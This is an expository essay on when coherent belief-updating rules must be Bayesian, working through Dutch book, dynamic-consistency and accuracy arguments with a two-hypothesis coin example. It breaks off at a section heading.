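# When a coherent rule for updating beliefs must be Bayesian

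## Updating rules and what it means to call one coherent

Bayesian inference is a method for revising beliefs in light of data. A person starts with probabilities for a set of hypotheses, observes something, and then adopts the hypotheses' probabilities conditional on the observation. Many statisticians and philosophers think this is the only reasonable way to revise beliefs. They argue that anyone who does it differently is incoherent, which means roughly that the person's opinions conflict with one another. In *The philosophy of statistics*, the statistician Dennis Lindley (2000) argued that uncertainties can be combined only by the rules of probability, and that statistical inference therefore rests on probability alone.

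People often summarize this view by saying that a rule for updating beliefs is coherent if and only if it is Bayesian. Mathematicians have proved several different theorems that fit this summary, and a reader can't tell from the summary alone which theorem supports it, or whether any does.

### Models, priors and posteriors

A statistical model is a family of probability distributions for the data, one for each possible value of an unknown parameter, usually written θ. The parameter may be a number, such as the average height in a population, or a label for one of several hypotheses. The function f(x; θ) gives the probability of data x when θ is the true value, or the probability density if the data are continuous. When x is fixed at the observed data, f(x; θ) is a function of θ alone, called the likelihood.

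The prior, π(θ), is the observer's probability distribution over the parameter before the data arrive. Prior and model together settle how probable each possible x was beforehand. This is the marginal probability

m(x) = sum over θ of f(x; θ) π(θ),

with an integral in place of the sum when θ varies continuously. Bayes' theorem then gives the posterior, the distribution over the parameter after the data:

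π(θ | x) = f(x; θ) π(θ) / m(x).

Nobody disputes Bayes' theorem, which follows from the ordinary definition of conditional probability. Weisberg gives that definition in *Varieties of Bayesianism*: the probability of H given D is P(H and D) / P(D), provided that P(D) is not zero. The dispute is about conditioning, the policy of replacing each old probability P(H) with the old conditional probability P(H | D) after learning D. When a person has a statistical model and learns x, conditioning is Bayes' rule.

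Even as a policy, conditioning requires care about exactly what the person has learned. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey, in *Changing your Mind; Conditioning*, showed that conditioning on D is equivalent to becoming certain of D while keeping every probability conditional on D unchanged. His example is a jelly bean from a bag in which the green beans are half lime and half mint. Someone draws a bean and sees that it is green, but she also sees its shade, and she knows that mint is twice as common as lime among beans of that shade. Her probability for mint should now be 2/3, although her old probability for mint given green was 1/2. De Cooman and Zaffalon, in *Updating beliefs with incomplete observations*, make a similar point with a medical test. A patient has a 99% chance of being healthy and testing negative, and a 1% chance of being ill and testing positive, but the result goes missing.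 Conditioning on "the result was either positive or negative" leaves the patient 99% likely to be healthy. But if the laboratory loses only positive results, the patient is certainly ill.

An updating rule is a function that gives, for each possible body of data, the belief distribution to hold after seeing it. Bayes' rule is one example, and ignoring the data is another.

### A coin with two possible biases

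One example is enough to show most of the differences that matter. A coin lands 1 or 0. Under hypothesis A the chance of a 1 is 0.8, and under hypothesis B it is 0.3. The observer gives each hypothesis a prior of 1/2 and sees a single toss, x, and learns nothing else. Multiplying priors by likelihoods gives the probability of each combination:

| | x = 1 | x = 0 | Prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 | 0.50 |
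| B | 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 | 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Total | 0.55 | 0.45 | 1 |

So P(x=1) = 0.55. Dividing each joint probability by its column total gives the posteriors P(A | 1) = 0.40/0.55 = 8/11 ≈ 0.727 and P(A | 0) = 0.10/0.45 = 2/9 ≈ 0.222. The average of the posteriors, weighted by the probabilities of the two outcomes, equals the prior: 0.55 × 8/11 + 0.45 × 2/9 = 0.5.

The same calculation is quicker with odds. Posterior odds equal prior odds times the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the data under one hypothesis divided by their probability under the other. Here the prior odds on A are 1 to 1. A toss of 1 multiplies them by 0.8/0.3 = 8/3, and a toss of 0 multiplies them by 0.2/0.7 = 2/7.

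### Fair prices

Most arguments about coherence represent degrees of belief as betting prices. Hájek, in *Dutch Book Arguments*, states the usual assumption that a person has degree of belief p in a proposition exactly when she values at p dollars a bet that pays one dollar if the proposition is true and nothing otherwise. That is her fair price, the most she would pay for the bet and the least she would sell it for. By her own probabilities, buying or selling the bet at that price has an expected value of zero.

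Suppose the observer prices a one-dollar bet on A at 50 cents and a one-dollar bet on B at 60 cents. A bookmaker can sell her both for $1.10, and since exactly one of them pays, she loses 10 cents whichever hypothesis is true. Such a set of bets is called a Dutch book. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* reports that Bruno de Finetti used "incoherent" for degrees of belief that allow one. Prices that break the probability axioms always allow a Dutch book, and prices that obey them never do, at least when the bettor may place only finitely many bets. Treating prices as a measure of belief is an idealisation. In Hájek's counterexample, someone who needs a dollar for the bus home will gamble at poor odds to get it, so her prices no longer match her opinions.

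The observer can also buy a conditional bet on A, which stands only if x = 1 and returns her money if x = 0. Given her other prices, the fair price is 0.40/0.55, about 73 cents, and any other price exposes her to a Dutch book. But she quotes that price before the toss, and it does not determine what she will quote for A after seeing a 1. Hájek notes that the requirement to obey the probability axioms does not specify how degrees of belief should change. Any argument for conditioning therefore needs more than that requirement.

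### Three loose terms: rule, coherent, Bayesian

In the coin example, an updating rule consists of two numbers, the probability of A after a 1 and the probability of A after a 0. Theorems differ in what these numbers represent. They may be a plan, as in *Coherent Predictions are Strategic* (1985), where David Lane and William Sudderth have a bookie post joint odds on two quantities and, for each value of the first, the odds he will offer on the second. The bookie thus states both his present opinions and his future ones.

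The numbers may instead be odds that someone posts only after seeing the data. Heath and Sudderth (1976), in *On Finitely Additive Priors, Coherence, and Extended Admissibility*, describe a game with three players. A master of ceremonies picks the parameter, draws x from the model, and shows x to a bookie and a gambler. The bookie posts odds on the parameter without ever announcing a prior, so his odds cannot be checked against one. The gambler then places a finite number of bets, and the master of ceremonies reveals the parameter to settle them.

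A third approach treats the rule as an operator and doesn't involve bets. The operator is a function that takes a whole belief distribution and a description of the data, and returns a new distribution. Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2013) take this approach in *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions*. Their operator can be applied repeatedly, unlike a pair of numbers for a single toss.

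Coherence has at least four meanings. Sure-loss coherence means that no set of bets, each fair by the agent's present beliefs or announced updating rule, loses money in every outcome. Expected-loss coherence applies to odds posted after the data, and means that no finite betting system against them has an expected gain of at least some fixed positive amount at every parameter value. Dynamic consistency is a condition on preferences, and requires that a plan the agent preferred before the data arrived is still the one she prefers afterwards. Order coherence means that updating on two pieces of data in turn gives the same result as updating on both at once. *Valid belief updates for prequentially additive loss functions arising in Semi-Modular Inference* (2022) uses the name "order coherence" for what Bissiri and colleagues call simply "coherence".

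A rule can have one of these properties without another, even in tiny cases. An observer who ignores the toss and always quotes 0.5 for A trivially satisfies order coherence, since ignoring two tosses in turn is the same as ignoring them together. But a gambler can bet 50 cents on A after a 1 and 50 cents on B after a 0, at even money. If A is true he expects to gain 0.8 × 50 − 0.2 × 50 = 30 cents, and if B is true he expects to gain 0.7 × 50 − 0.3 × 50 = 20 cents. Her odds therefore fail expected-loss coherence. The gambler can still lose on a particular toss, for instance when A is true and the coin lands 0, so these bets are not a sure loss for her. This difference has caused confusion in print. Heath and Sudderth describe their decision maker as coherent in de Finetti's sense, but a reviewer of their later paper, *Coherent inference from improper priors and from finitely additive priors*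 (1989), remarked that their notion is not de Finetti's.

"Bayesian" also has several meanings. Weisberg, speaking loosely, calls any theory of non-deductive reasoning Bayesian if it uses probability theory to formulate its rules, but this definition is far too broad to use in a theorem. A stricter definition requires a Bayesian to condition her own prior, the one she held and could have bet on before seeing the data. Another requires only that her posteriors match what Bayes' rule would give from some prior, whether or not that prior is hers.

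In the coin example, for any prior strictly between 0 and 1, the odds on A are 8/3 times the prior odds after a 1 and 2/7 times the prior odds after a 0, so the odds after a 1 are always 28/3 times the odds after a 0. A pair of posteriors strictly between 0 and 1 matches some prior exactly when its odds have that ratio. Consider an observer who quotes 0.4 for A after a 1 and 1/15 after a 0. Her odds are 2/3 and 1/14, which have the ratio 28/3, and Bayes' rule gives the same posteriors from a prior of 0.2. If she posts odds only after the toss, Heath and Sudderth's gambler cannot exploit her, because they proved that posted odds are coherent in their sense when they are the posterior of some prior. Now suppose that she had also priced A at 0.5 before the toss. A bookmaker sells her the bet on A for 50 cents and, after the toss, buys it back for 40 cents or for about 7 cents, so she loses either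 way. Her posteriors are the same in both cases, but only in the second can the bookmaker also trade at her earlier price.

Heath and Sudderth's full result also uses a broader definition of "prior". It says that an updating rule is coherent if and only if it is Bayesian for some prior, once finitely additive priors are allowed. These are priors whose probabilities add up over finitely many exclusive events but perhaps not over infinitely many. With two hypotheses, the broader definition makes no difference.

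### Three things called generalised Bayes

The phrase "generalised Bayes" adds to the trouble, because separate groups of researchers have attached it to different extensions of Bayes' rule. In the large recent literature that McAlinn and Takanashi (2026), in *When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?*, examine, it means loss-based updating. The analyst chooses a loss function ℓ(θ, x), a score for how badly the value θ fits the data x, and updates by

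new belief in θ ∝ π(θ) × exp(−η ℓ(θ, x)),

where ∝ means "proportional to" and η, the learning rate, is a positive number that sets how strongly the loss moves beliefs. Bissiri and colleagues, who build the scale into the loss and so write the formula without η, want a method for people who care about one feature of a population and have no credible model of the rest. Someone interested in a median, for example, can use |θ − x| as the loss and never write down a distribution for the data. If the loss is the negative log-likelihood, −log f(x; θ), and η = 1, the exponential is just the likelihood and the formula is Bayes' rule.

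Using the same loss with η = 1/2 replaces the coin's likelihood ratios with their square roots. The probability of A becomes about 0.620 after a 1 and 0.348 after a 0, a smaller change than Bayes' rule gives. No prior under the coin's model gives both posteriors, because the ratio of their odds is about 3.06 and would have to be 28/3. The update is still order coherent because losses add in the exponent, whether they are applied together or one at a time. McAlinn and Takanashi accordingly distinguish a belief posterior, a conditional belief derived from a joint probability model, from a decision posterior, a randomised decision rule that the analyst picks to suit a loss. They argue that both can be coherent, but in different senses.

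An older use of the phrase "generalised Bayes" concerns improper priors, which are weightings with infinite total mass that an analyst puts into Bayes' formula as if they were probability distributions. Druilhet and Saint Loubert Bié (2026), in *Inconsistency between Frequentist and Bayesian inference, approximation of improper priors*, recall a standard example. A single observation x comes from a normal distribution with unknown mean θ and variance 1, and the prior weighting is exp(aθ) for some constant a. This weighting has infinite mass for every a, but the formula still gives a proper posterior, which is normal with mean x + a and variance 1. The estimate x + a minimises expected squared error under that posterior, and statisticians call it a generalised Bayes estimator. Its average squared error is 1 + a² for every true θ, compared with 1 for the plain estimate x, so unless a = 0 it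 is worse for every θ. They caution against blaming the infinite mass for this, because a proper prior combined with an altered loss function produces the same estimator.

Peter Walley's Generalised Bayes Rule belongs to the theory of imprecise probabilities, which drops the assumption that everyone has a single fair price. A person may be willing to buy a bet only below one price and to sell it only above a higher one, with no preference in between. De Cooman and Zaffalon explain that such opinions correspond to a set of probability distributions. When every distribution in the set gives the observed data at least some fixed positive probability, Walley's rule applies Bayes' rule to each of them and takes the lowest result as the new buying price. If the coin's observer says only that her prior for A lies between 0.4 and 0.6, then her probability for A lies between 0.64 and 0.8 after a 1,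 and between 0.16 and 0.3 after a 0. Having seen a 1, she would buy a one-dollar bet on A for anything under 64 cents and sell it for anything over 80.

Jeffrey's "generalized conditioning" has a similar name but a different purpose, handling evidence that leaves a person uncertain. An observer who glimpses the coin in poor light and becomes 90% sure that it landed 1 averages the two posteriors for A with weights 0.9 and 0.1, which gives A a probability of about 0.677.

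## Arguments for planning to condition

In 1967 the philosopher Ian Hacking objected that the probability axioms do not settle how beliefs should change, as Skyrms reports in *Coherence*. Personalism is the view that probabilities are personal degrees of belief. Hacking called conditioning the "dynamic assumption of personalism" and argued that nobody could derive conditioning from coherence. Philosophers and economists have since tried to derive it from betting losses, consistent preferences and accuracy. Their arguments apply most directly to a plan made before the data arrive.

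### The Lewis–Teller betting argument

David Lewis wrote the betting argument as a course handout in 1972, and Paul Teller published it in 1973 with full credit, as Lewis recounts in *Why conditionalize?* (online edition 2010). Skyrms (1993), in *A Mistake in Dynamic Coherence Arguments?*, gives a compact version. A person posts fair prices today and makes her updating rule public. Tomorrow she observes one of finitely many possible outcomes, each of which had positive probability, and the day after that she trades again at the prices given by her rule.

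Take the coin from the previous section, where the observer's probability for a 1 is 0.55 and her probability for A given a 1 is 8/11, or about 0.727. Suppose that she plans to move to 0.6 if she sees a 1. A bookmaker who knows this makes three trades with her:

- Before the toss, he sells her a one-dollar bet on A for $0.727, with her money back if the coin lands 0.
- Also before the toss, he sells her for $0.07 a side bet that pays $0.127 if the coin lands 1. The price is fair, since 0.55 × 0.127 = 0.07.
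- If the coin lands 1, he buys back the bet on A for $0.60, which is then her fair price.

| Her gain or loss | x = 1, A true | x = 1, B true | x = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Called-off bet | +0.273 | −0.727 | 0 |
| Buy-back | −0.400 | +0.600 | no trade |
| Side bet | +0.057 | +0.057 | −0.070 |
| Total | −0.070 | −0.070 | −0.070 |

She loses 7 cents whatever happens. Without the side bet she would lose 12.7 cents after a 1 and break even after a 0, so the side bet only spreads the loss over every outcome. In general, if her plan sets the probability of A after some observation e lower than P(A | e) by δ, her certain loss is δ × P(e). If the plan sets it too high, the bookmaker reverses every trade.

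Skyrms argues in *Coherence* that the observer has two prices for the same thing. She can bet on A conditional on a 1 by buying the called-off bet now, or by setting money aside and buying a bet on A once she has seen a 1. Both methods give the same results, but she prices one at 73 cents and the other at 60 cents.

Someone who plans to condition has no such gap. After a 1 she trades A at 8/11, which is already her price for the called-off bet, and her price after a 0 likewise matches the corresponding called-off bet. Every later trade the bookmaker could make with her is therefore equivalent to one he could make before the toss, so his whole strategy is equivalent to a finite set of bets at her present fair prices. By her own probabilities those bets have a total expected value of zero, so they can't lose money in every outcome. Rescorla, in *A Dutch Book Theorem and Converse Dutch Book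 Theorem for Kolmogorov Conditionalization*, credits this converse to a 1987 paper by Skyrms. Together the two theorems imply that conditioning is the only plan that avoids a sure loss in this setting.

The argument requires the possible observations to form a partition, a list of exclusive possibilities of which exactly one will occur. The observer must know this list in advance, and each possibility must have positive probability. She must learn which one occurred and nothing more. She must also have a plan for updating, and the bookmaker must know it. The argument does not cover someone who posts odds only after seeing the data, and the condition that applies to her is expected-loss coherence.

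Finally, her prices must add, so that she values a package of bets at the sum of their separate prices. Critics have objected that real prices often don't add. Skyrms mentions a bet that pays both a sow and a boar, which may be worth more than separate bets on each animal combined, and money itself matters less to someone who already has plenty. He replies by measuring payoffs in utility, a scale of how much the person values each outcome, and defining the sum of two bets as the bet whose utility in each outcome is the sum of theirs. On that definition, interactions between goods don't count against addition, just as arithmetic isn't refuted when a quart of water and a quart of alcohol make less than two quarts of liquid. To reject this reply, a critic has to dispute utility theory itself, as some do.

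### From the plan to the later act

The observer could avoid the Dutch book by making no plan. *Dutch book arguments and consistency* concedes Hacking's point that a person who picks new probabilities after learning something, by whatever method, is not open to a Dutch book. Only someone who has fixed a rule in advance is exposed. Skyrms agrees that Lewis's proof does not show that anyone must have an updating rule.

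David Christensen, in *Clever Bookies and Coherent Beliefs* (1991), questioned whether a sure loss on bets made at different times shows that a person is irrational, by comparing it with a couple's sure loss. If a husband prices a bet on A at 70 cents and his wife prices it at 60, a bookmaker can buy from her, sell to him and keep 10 cents. The couple is certain to lose, but nobody would call either spouse irrational merely for disagreeing. Christensen saw no obvious reason to hold a person's Monday and Tuesday opinions to a stricter standard.

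The usual reply to Christensen's comparison of a person's later self to her husband is that she is more closely related to her later self, because she makes plans that she herself will carry out. Pettigrew and Briggs (2018), in *An Accuracy-Dominance Argument for Conditionalization*, discuss a principle of Sarah Paul's called Diachronic Continence, which forbids dropping a plan unless something happens that the plan did not allow for. Anyone who accepts it can infer that she should condition from the claim that she should plan to condition. Without such a principle, the betting argument supports only planning to condition, and Pettigrew and Briggs call the extra assumptions controversial. Christensen's comparison does not seem to me to affect the argument about plans, since the observer holds her present prices and her plan at the same time and both are hers.

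### Van Fraassen's reflection principle

Bas van Fraassen noticed in 1984 that the same betting strategy supports a much stronger requirement, which he called Reflection. If a person thinks she may later have probability r for a hypothesis H, her present probability for H, given that she will have probability r for it, must be r. Someone who is sure she will condition on the coin toss satisfies Reflection automatically, because she will have probability 8/11 for A exactly when the coin lands 1, and her present probability for A given a 1 is 8/11.

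Reflection looks wrong when people expect their judgement to fail. Ulysses knows that the Sirens' song will make him confident of sailing past safely. Suppose he now gives safe passage a probability of 0.05 if he hears the song, and expects to give it 0.95 once he does. A bookmaker can buy a $1 bet on safe passage from him for 5 cents today and sell it back for 95 cents during the song. Ulysses loses 90 cents, yet he would be wrong to raise his present probability to 0.95. If he can lose money this way while his present opinion is sensible, perhaps the betting argument proves nothing about the coin either.

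Van Fraassen accepted both conclusions. Maher (1992), in *Diachronic Rationality*, rejected Reflection and called the betting argument for it fallacious, but held that under suitable conditions it is irrational to change one's beliefs in a way that violates it. On this view, a person errs by making the change, not by foreseeing it, and the advice to condition is a special case. Rachael Briggs proposed a test to distinguish betting arguments that reveal incoherence from those that reveal only self-doubt. Mahtani, in *Diachronic Dutch book arguments*, objects that the test's standard for coherence is too strict and that the test misclassifies some cases of self-doubt.

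Rescorla, in *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books*, identifies a more concrete difference. The bookmaker who exploits Ulysses must know what Ulysses believes during the song. If the bookmaker wrongly thinks that the song has failed, he won't offer the second bet, and if the ship is then wrecked, Ulysses keeps the 5 cents. People don't have infallible access to one another's beliefs, or even to their own, so the loss is not certain. To exploit the coin observer, the bookmaker needs to know her announced rule and the result of the toss. Rescorla proves, without assuming infallible access to beliefs, that anyone who follows a rule other than conditioning faces a sure loss. He leaves open whether that is a good reason to condition, but his proof removes the objection that the betting arguments for conditioning and for Reflection must succeed or fail together.

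### Dynamic consistency

Economists usually reach conditioning without a bookmaker, by requiring that the observer's preferences among plans survive the arrival of the data. Suppose that she ranks options by expected utility at both times, and that after the toss she cares only about what can still happen. Take two options that differ only if the coin lands 1, and let d_A and d_B be the differences in utility between them when A or B is true. Before the toss, the difference in expected utility is

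0.40 d_A + 0.15 d_B.

After a 1, if her new probability for A is q, the difference is

q d_A + (1 − q) d_B.

These must have the same sign for every possible d_A and d_B, or she would reverse some preference. So the two pairs of weights must be in the same proportion, which gives q/(1 − q) = 0.40/0.15 and q = 8/11.

The observer who plans to move to 0.6 reverses a preference. Suppose she is offered a bet on A at 65 cents that stands only if the coin lands 1. Before the toss, its expected value to her is 0.40 − 0.65 × 0.55, a gain of 4.25 cents. If the coin lands 1, she then expects to lose 5 cents on the bet and wants to cancel it. So before the toss she would pay up to 4.25 cents to stop herself from cancelling.

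In *Dynamically Consistent Beliefs Must Be Bayesian* (1993), Larry Epstein and Michel Le Breton showed, without assuming expected utility, that if a person's preferences reveal a consistent ranking of events by likelihood, and she can update those preferences in a dynamically consistent way, her beliefs must be probabilities. Paolo Ghirardato's *Revisiting Savage in a Conditional World* (2002) derives both expected utility and conditioning from axioms on preferences before and after each event, including dynamic consistency.

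Peter Brown's 1976 argument for conditioning is based on the decisions it leads to, and *Accuracy-based argument for Conditionalization* (2013) gives the short proof. After each observation, a person who conditions chooses the action with the highest expected utility by her conditional probabilities. The average of these expected utilities, weighted by the prior probability of each observation, is therefore at least as high as under any other updating rule. In the 65-cent example, if the bet is offered only after a 1, a planner who conditions accepts it and has an expected gain of 4.25 cents, while the planner who moves to 0.6 declines it and gains nothing.

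Patrick Maher, partly inspired by Isaac Levi, objected that a person who foresees her own change of mind will see the Dutch book coming and refuse to bet today. Skyrms replied that refusing does not protect her. If the coin observer refuses today, the bookmaker can still offer her 60 cents for a bet on A after a 1, and under her own rule she will accept. She now considers that bet worth 72.7 cents if a 1 comes up, and she gives a 1 a probability of 0.55, so refusing costs her an expected 7 cents, the same as betting. If the bookmaker adds a tiny premium to each trade, betting today has the higher expected value for her, because she collects more premiums.

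If the bookmaker shares her prior and conditions, he isn't bluffing either, because he will want to buy at 60 cents. Skyrms's reply changes the argument, though. The observer who refuses to bet today no longer faces a certain loss, since after a 1 she keeps the 60 cents if B is true. She still faces an expected loss, but this gives her a reason to object only if she cares about expected value.

### Accuracy

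Money and preference may seem irrelevant to what a person should believe. Rescorla asks why vulnerability to a bookmaker, a practical defect, should count as a defect in a person's opinions. In *Justifying conditionalisation*, Greaves and Wallace (2006) appeal instead to closeness to the truth, a value that belongs to belief itself.

Pettigrew and Briggs begin the argument with a measure of inaccuracy, which compares a person's probabilities with the truth. The best-known measure is the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between each probability and 1 if the proposition is true, or 0 if it is false. The Brier score is strictly proper, meaning that anyone with coherent probabilities expects her own to be less inaccurate than any others. An updating plan's score in each possible state of the world is the score of the probabilities she would end up with in that state. Greaves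 and Wallace add the norm that a person should choose the plan with the lowest expected inaccuracy, calculated using her present probabilities.

The theorem can be proved one observation at a time. The expected inaccuracy of a plan is the sum, over observations e, of P(e) times the expected inaccuracy, under P(· | e), of the probabilities planned for e. By strict propriety, each term is lowest when those planned probabilities are P(· | e). In the coin example, if only the proposition A is scored, conditioning has an expected Brier score of about 0.187. Moving the probability of A to 0.6 after a 1 raises the score to 0.196, and ignoring the toss raises it to 0.25.

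This argument also concerns a plan, but in *Reviving an old argument for Conditionalization* (2023) Pettigrew defends one, first made with Hannes Leitgeb, that applies after the evidence arrives. The person chooses the new probabilities that score best under her old weights, counting only the states that the evidence leaves open. After a 1, those weights are 0.40 for A and 0.15 for B, and the new probability q of A that minimises 0.40(1 − q)² + 0.15q² is 8/11. But an opponent who doubts that her earlier opinions have authority now will also doubt these weights.

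Pettigrew and Briggs raise two objections to the expected-accuracy argument. First, some decision theorists reject maximising expected value, because they think a rational person may be more averse to risk than it allows. Second, a plan with poor expected accuracy is unwise but not inconsistent, like buying a lottery ticket. Pettigrew and Briggs therefore argue from dominance, where an alternative does better in every state. They score a strategy, which is a prior together with a plan, by adding the inaccuracy of the prior to that of the later probabilities. They prove that for every strategy that fails to condition, another strategy with coherent probabilities and a conditioning plan is more accurate in every state.

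The coin observer has such a rival, whose prior is in the table below. The rival conditions on the toss, so its probability for A becomes about 0.644 after a 1 and 2/9 after a 0. The inaccuracy is the Brier score over the four combinations, before and after the toss.

| Truth | Her prior | Rival prior | Her inaccuracy | Rival's inaccuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, x = 1 | 0.400 | 0.360 | 0.835 | 0.830 |
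| B, x = 1 | 0.150 | 0.199 | 1.735 | 1.728 |
| A, x = 0 | 0.100 | 0.098 | 2.325 | 2.310 |
| B, x = 0 | 0.350 | 0.343 | 0.714 | 0.709 |

The rival has a different prior as well as a different plan, so dominance shows only that she should not combine her prior with her plan. It doesn't show which of them she should change. If she is confident of her prior, she should keep it and condition, since no strategy has lower expected inaccuracy by that prior.

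Pettigrew and Briggs also claimed that no strategy dominates one that conditions. Nielsen (2021), in *Accuracy-Dominance and Conditionalization*, found a counterexample. A person gives one of three possible worlds probability zero, and plans, if she learns that it is the actual one, to become certain that a different one is actual. This plan counts as conditioning under their definition, which requires only that P(H and e) equal P(e) times the new probability of H, since both sides are zero. Planning to believe what she learns would be more accurate in that world and just as accurate in the others. Nielsen proves corrected theorems. The problem cannot arise when every observation has positive probability, as with the coin, because a conditioner then expects her strategy to be strictly more accurate than any other, which would be impossible if another did at least as well in every world.

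A deeper objection is to the premise that accuracy is the only thing of value in belief, which Lewis, Fallis and Fitelson (2024) doubt in *Accuracy-First Epistemology and Scientific Progress*. If they are right, the theorems still hold, but a person might have good reason to accept a less accurate plan.

### Evidence that does not form a partition

All these proofs sum over a list of observations and assume that exactly one of them will occur. Nielsen keeps this assumption for convenience but calls it "not really philosophically defensible". In *Diachronic Dutch Books and Evidential Import* (2019), Gallow points out that the betting theorems also need non-trivial assumptions about what evidence a person might get.

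Suppose that a faulty camera films the toss. If the coin lands 1, the camera shows the result half the time and a blank screen otherwise. If it lands 0, the screen is always blank. The observer might learn from a 1 on the screen that the coin landed 1, and from a blank only that it landed either way. These two propositions overlap, so they aren't a partition. If she conditions on them, her probability for A moves to 8/11 after a 1 and stays at 0.5 after a blank. But a blank screen has probability 0.725, and the probability that A is true and the screen is blank is 0.30, so her probability for A given a blank is about 0.414. Staying at 0.5 exposes her to a sure loss of 6.25 cents.

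The remedy, as with the missing medical result, is to condition on the fact that the screen was blank. "The screen showed a 1" and "the screen was blank" do form a partition, and all three kinds of argument then support 0.414. This works because she can tell which of the two happened. People who cannot tell exactly what their evidence is, such as someone who glimpses a shape at dusk, may have no such partition to use.

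### Jeffrey's rule and rigidity

Richard Jeffrey built his rule for cases like the glimpse at dusk. Jeffrey, in *Bayesianism with a Human Face*, borrows an example from Persi Diaconis and Sandy Zabell. You are about to hear a recording of Shakespeare and know that the reader is either Laurence Olivier or John Gielgud, with about even chances. When you hear the voice you become 90% sure that it is Gielgud. Something definite in the sound persuaded you, but you couldn't put it into a sentence and condition on that. Jeffrey's rule averages over the two readers, as it did over the two results of the dimly seen coin:

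new P(H) = 0.1 × old P(H | Olivier) + 0.9 × old P(H | Gielgud).

If H is the claim that the reader loved Vivien Leigh, and H has probability 0.95 if the reader was Olivier and 0.05 if he was Gielgud, then the new probability of H is 0.14.

Jeffrey proved that the rule is correct exactly when the change is rigid, meaning that the experience leaves the probability of H given each reader unchanged. This is plausible in the Vivien Leigh example, since nothing in the voice bears on whether Olivier loved her. Rigidity fails if the experience also provides information about H in another way. If the observer who glimpsed the coin in poor light also noticed that it was worn in a way typical of coins with bias A, her probability for A given a 1 should rise, and averaging her old conditional probabilities over 1 and 0 will give the wrong answer. Ordinary conditioning needs rigidity too, as in the jelly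 bean example.

Jeffrey thought that coherence at each moment, together with rigidity, was enough to justify his rule. In *Coherence*, Skyrms connects the rule with the betting argument by treating the experience as evidence about the observer herself. Suppose she conditions on the proposition that her probability for a 1 has become 0.9. If that proposition bears on A only through the result of the toss, conditioning on it gives the same answer as Jeffrey's rule. Leitgeb and Pettigrew (2010), however, in *An Objective Justification of Bayesianism II*, derive ordinary conditioning from a norm of minimising inaccuracy but find that Jeffrey's rule violates that norm.

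Yablo (*Fine-Grained Evidence*, 2026) argues that rigidity can fail even when a person becomes certain of a plain proposition. Al, Betty and Cleo each toss a fair coin, and you learn that Al's or Betty's landed heads. The prior probability of three heads was 1/8 and that of the evidence was 3/4, so conditioning gives three heads a probability of 1/6. That is right if someone tells you only that Al's and Betty's coins did not both land tails. But suppose you see one of the two land heads, without knowing whose it is, and cannot see the other. The hidden coin and Cleo's each still have an even chance of heads, so the probability of three heads is 1/4. The probability that both Al's and Betty's coins landed heads, given that at least one did, has risen from 1/3 to 1/2, so rigidity fails. If you then see a head a second time, and judge it 3/4 likely that you have seen Al's coin at some point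 and 3/4 likely that you have seen Betty's, the probability of three heads becomes 3/8.

An orthodox Bayesian will answer that you learned more than the plain proposition. You also learned, for example, that the coin on the left landed heads, and conditioning on that gives 1/4 without any new rule. Yablo accepts that there is nothing definitively wrong with this, but objects that the fuller description of how the evidence arrived may be too much for a person to work with. His own rule lets the experience change the probability of each way the proposition could be true, and not only the probability of the proposition itself. For the orthodox Bayesian, his example shows how much the arguments for conditioning depend on the person learning "nothing more", since the probability warranted after learning the same sentence is 1/6, 1/4 or 3/8 depending on how the person came to know it.

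## Odds posted after the data and the theorem of Heath and Sudderth

The arguments for planning to condition start from a prior that the person already holds, and the betting version also assumes she has announced an updating rule. Many statistical analyses provide neither. An analyst chooses a model, studies the data and reports that the parameter lies in some range with probability 95%. She stated no probabilities before seeing the data, so a bookmaker has no earlier odds to bet against, but he can still bet against the probabilities she reports.

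In 1959 Robert Buehler described inference as a game between Peter, who makes probability statements about a parameter, and Paul, who bets against them. *Coherent Odds and Bayesian Odds* (Quiring, 1972) recounts how two 1969 papers, one by Jerome Cornfield and the other by David Freedman and Roger Purves, worked out which statements Paul cannot exploit when the parameter and the data can each take only finitely many values. Heath and Sudderth published the extension to infinite sets in 1978.

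### A round of the game

Heath and Sudderth took their three-player game, outlined in the first section, from Freedman and Purves. In the coin example, the coin lands 1 with chance 0.8 under hypothesis A and 0.3 under hypothesis B. The master of ceremonies chooses between A and B in any way he likes, not necessarily at random. After he shows the toss, the bookie posts odds on A. Odds of 3 to 2 amount to a price of 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if A is true. The gambler then buys or sells as many tickets as he likes at that price before the hypothesis is revealed.

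With more than two hypotheses, the bookie posts odds on every set of parameter values, and the gambler may bet on any finite number of these sets. Eaton (2008) explains in *Dutch book in simple multivariate normal prediction* that the bookie regards all the gambler's trades as fair. The gambler cannot usefully bet on the toss, because everyone has seen it before the betting opens.

Write q(x, C) for the price that the bookie posts, after data x, on the claim that the parameter lies in the set C. A simple betting system consists of a set C(x) and a number of tickets b(x) for each possible x, with a negative number when the gambler sells. If the true parameter value is θ, his expected gain is

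E(θ) = sum over x of f(x; θ) × b(x) × [1(θ in C(x)) − q(x, C(x))],

where 1(θ in C(x)) equals 1 if θ lies in C(x) and 0 otherwise. Heath and Sudderth call the posted odds coherent if no finite number of simple systems have expected gains that add up to at least some fixed amount ε > 0 at every θ. This is expected-loss coherence.

Suppose that the bookie posts 0.6 on A after a 1 and 0.4 on A after a 0. These numbers look reasonable, since each toss moves her a little in the right direction. The gambler buys one ticket on A after a 1 and sells one ticket on A after a 0. His expected gains are

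E(A) = 0.8 × 0.40 − 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.20,

E(B) = −0.3 × 0.60 + 0.7 × 0.40 = 0.10.

He gains at least 10 cents a round on average, whichever hypothesis is true, so her odds are incoherent.

Selling a ticket on A for 40 cents has the same result as buying a ticket on B for 60 cents, so the gambler in effect always pays 60 cents for a ticket on the hypothesis that the toss favours. The toss favours the true hypothesis 80% of the time if A is true and 70% of the time if B is true, so the ticket is worth at least 70 cents on average. The gambler profits because the bookie gives the favoured hypothesis a probability of only 60%.

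In 1976 Mervyn Stone called a gap of this kind "strong inconsistency". It occurs when some quantity has a lower expected value under the posterior, for every x, than under the model, for every θ. Eaton and Freedman, in *Dutch book against some ‘objective’ priors*, prove that posted probabilities are strongly inconsistent exactly when a gambler has a system against them. They describe the gap as two prices for one lottery, which is worth at least the higher price before the data and which the bookie will always sell for the lower price afterwards.

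### Winning on average and winning for certain

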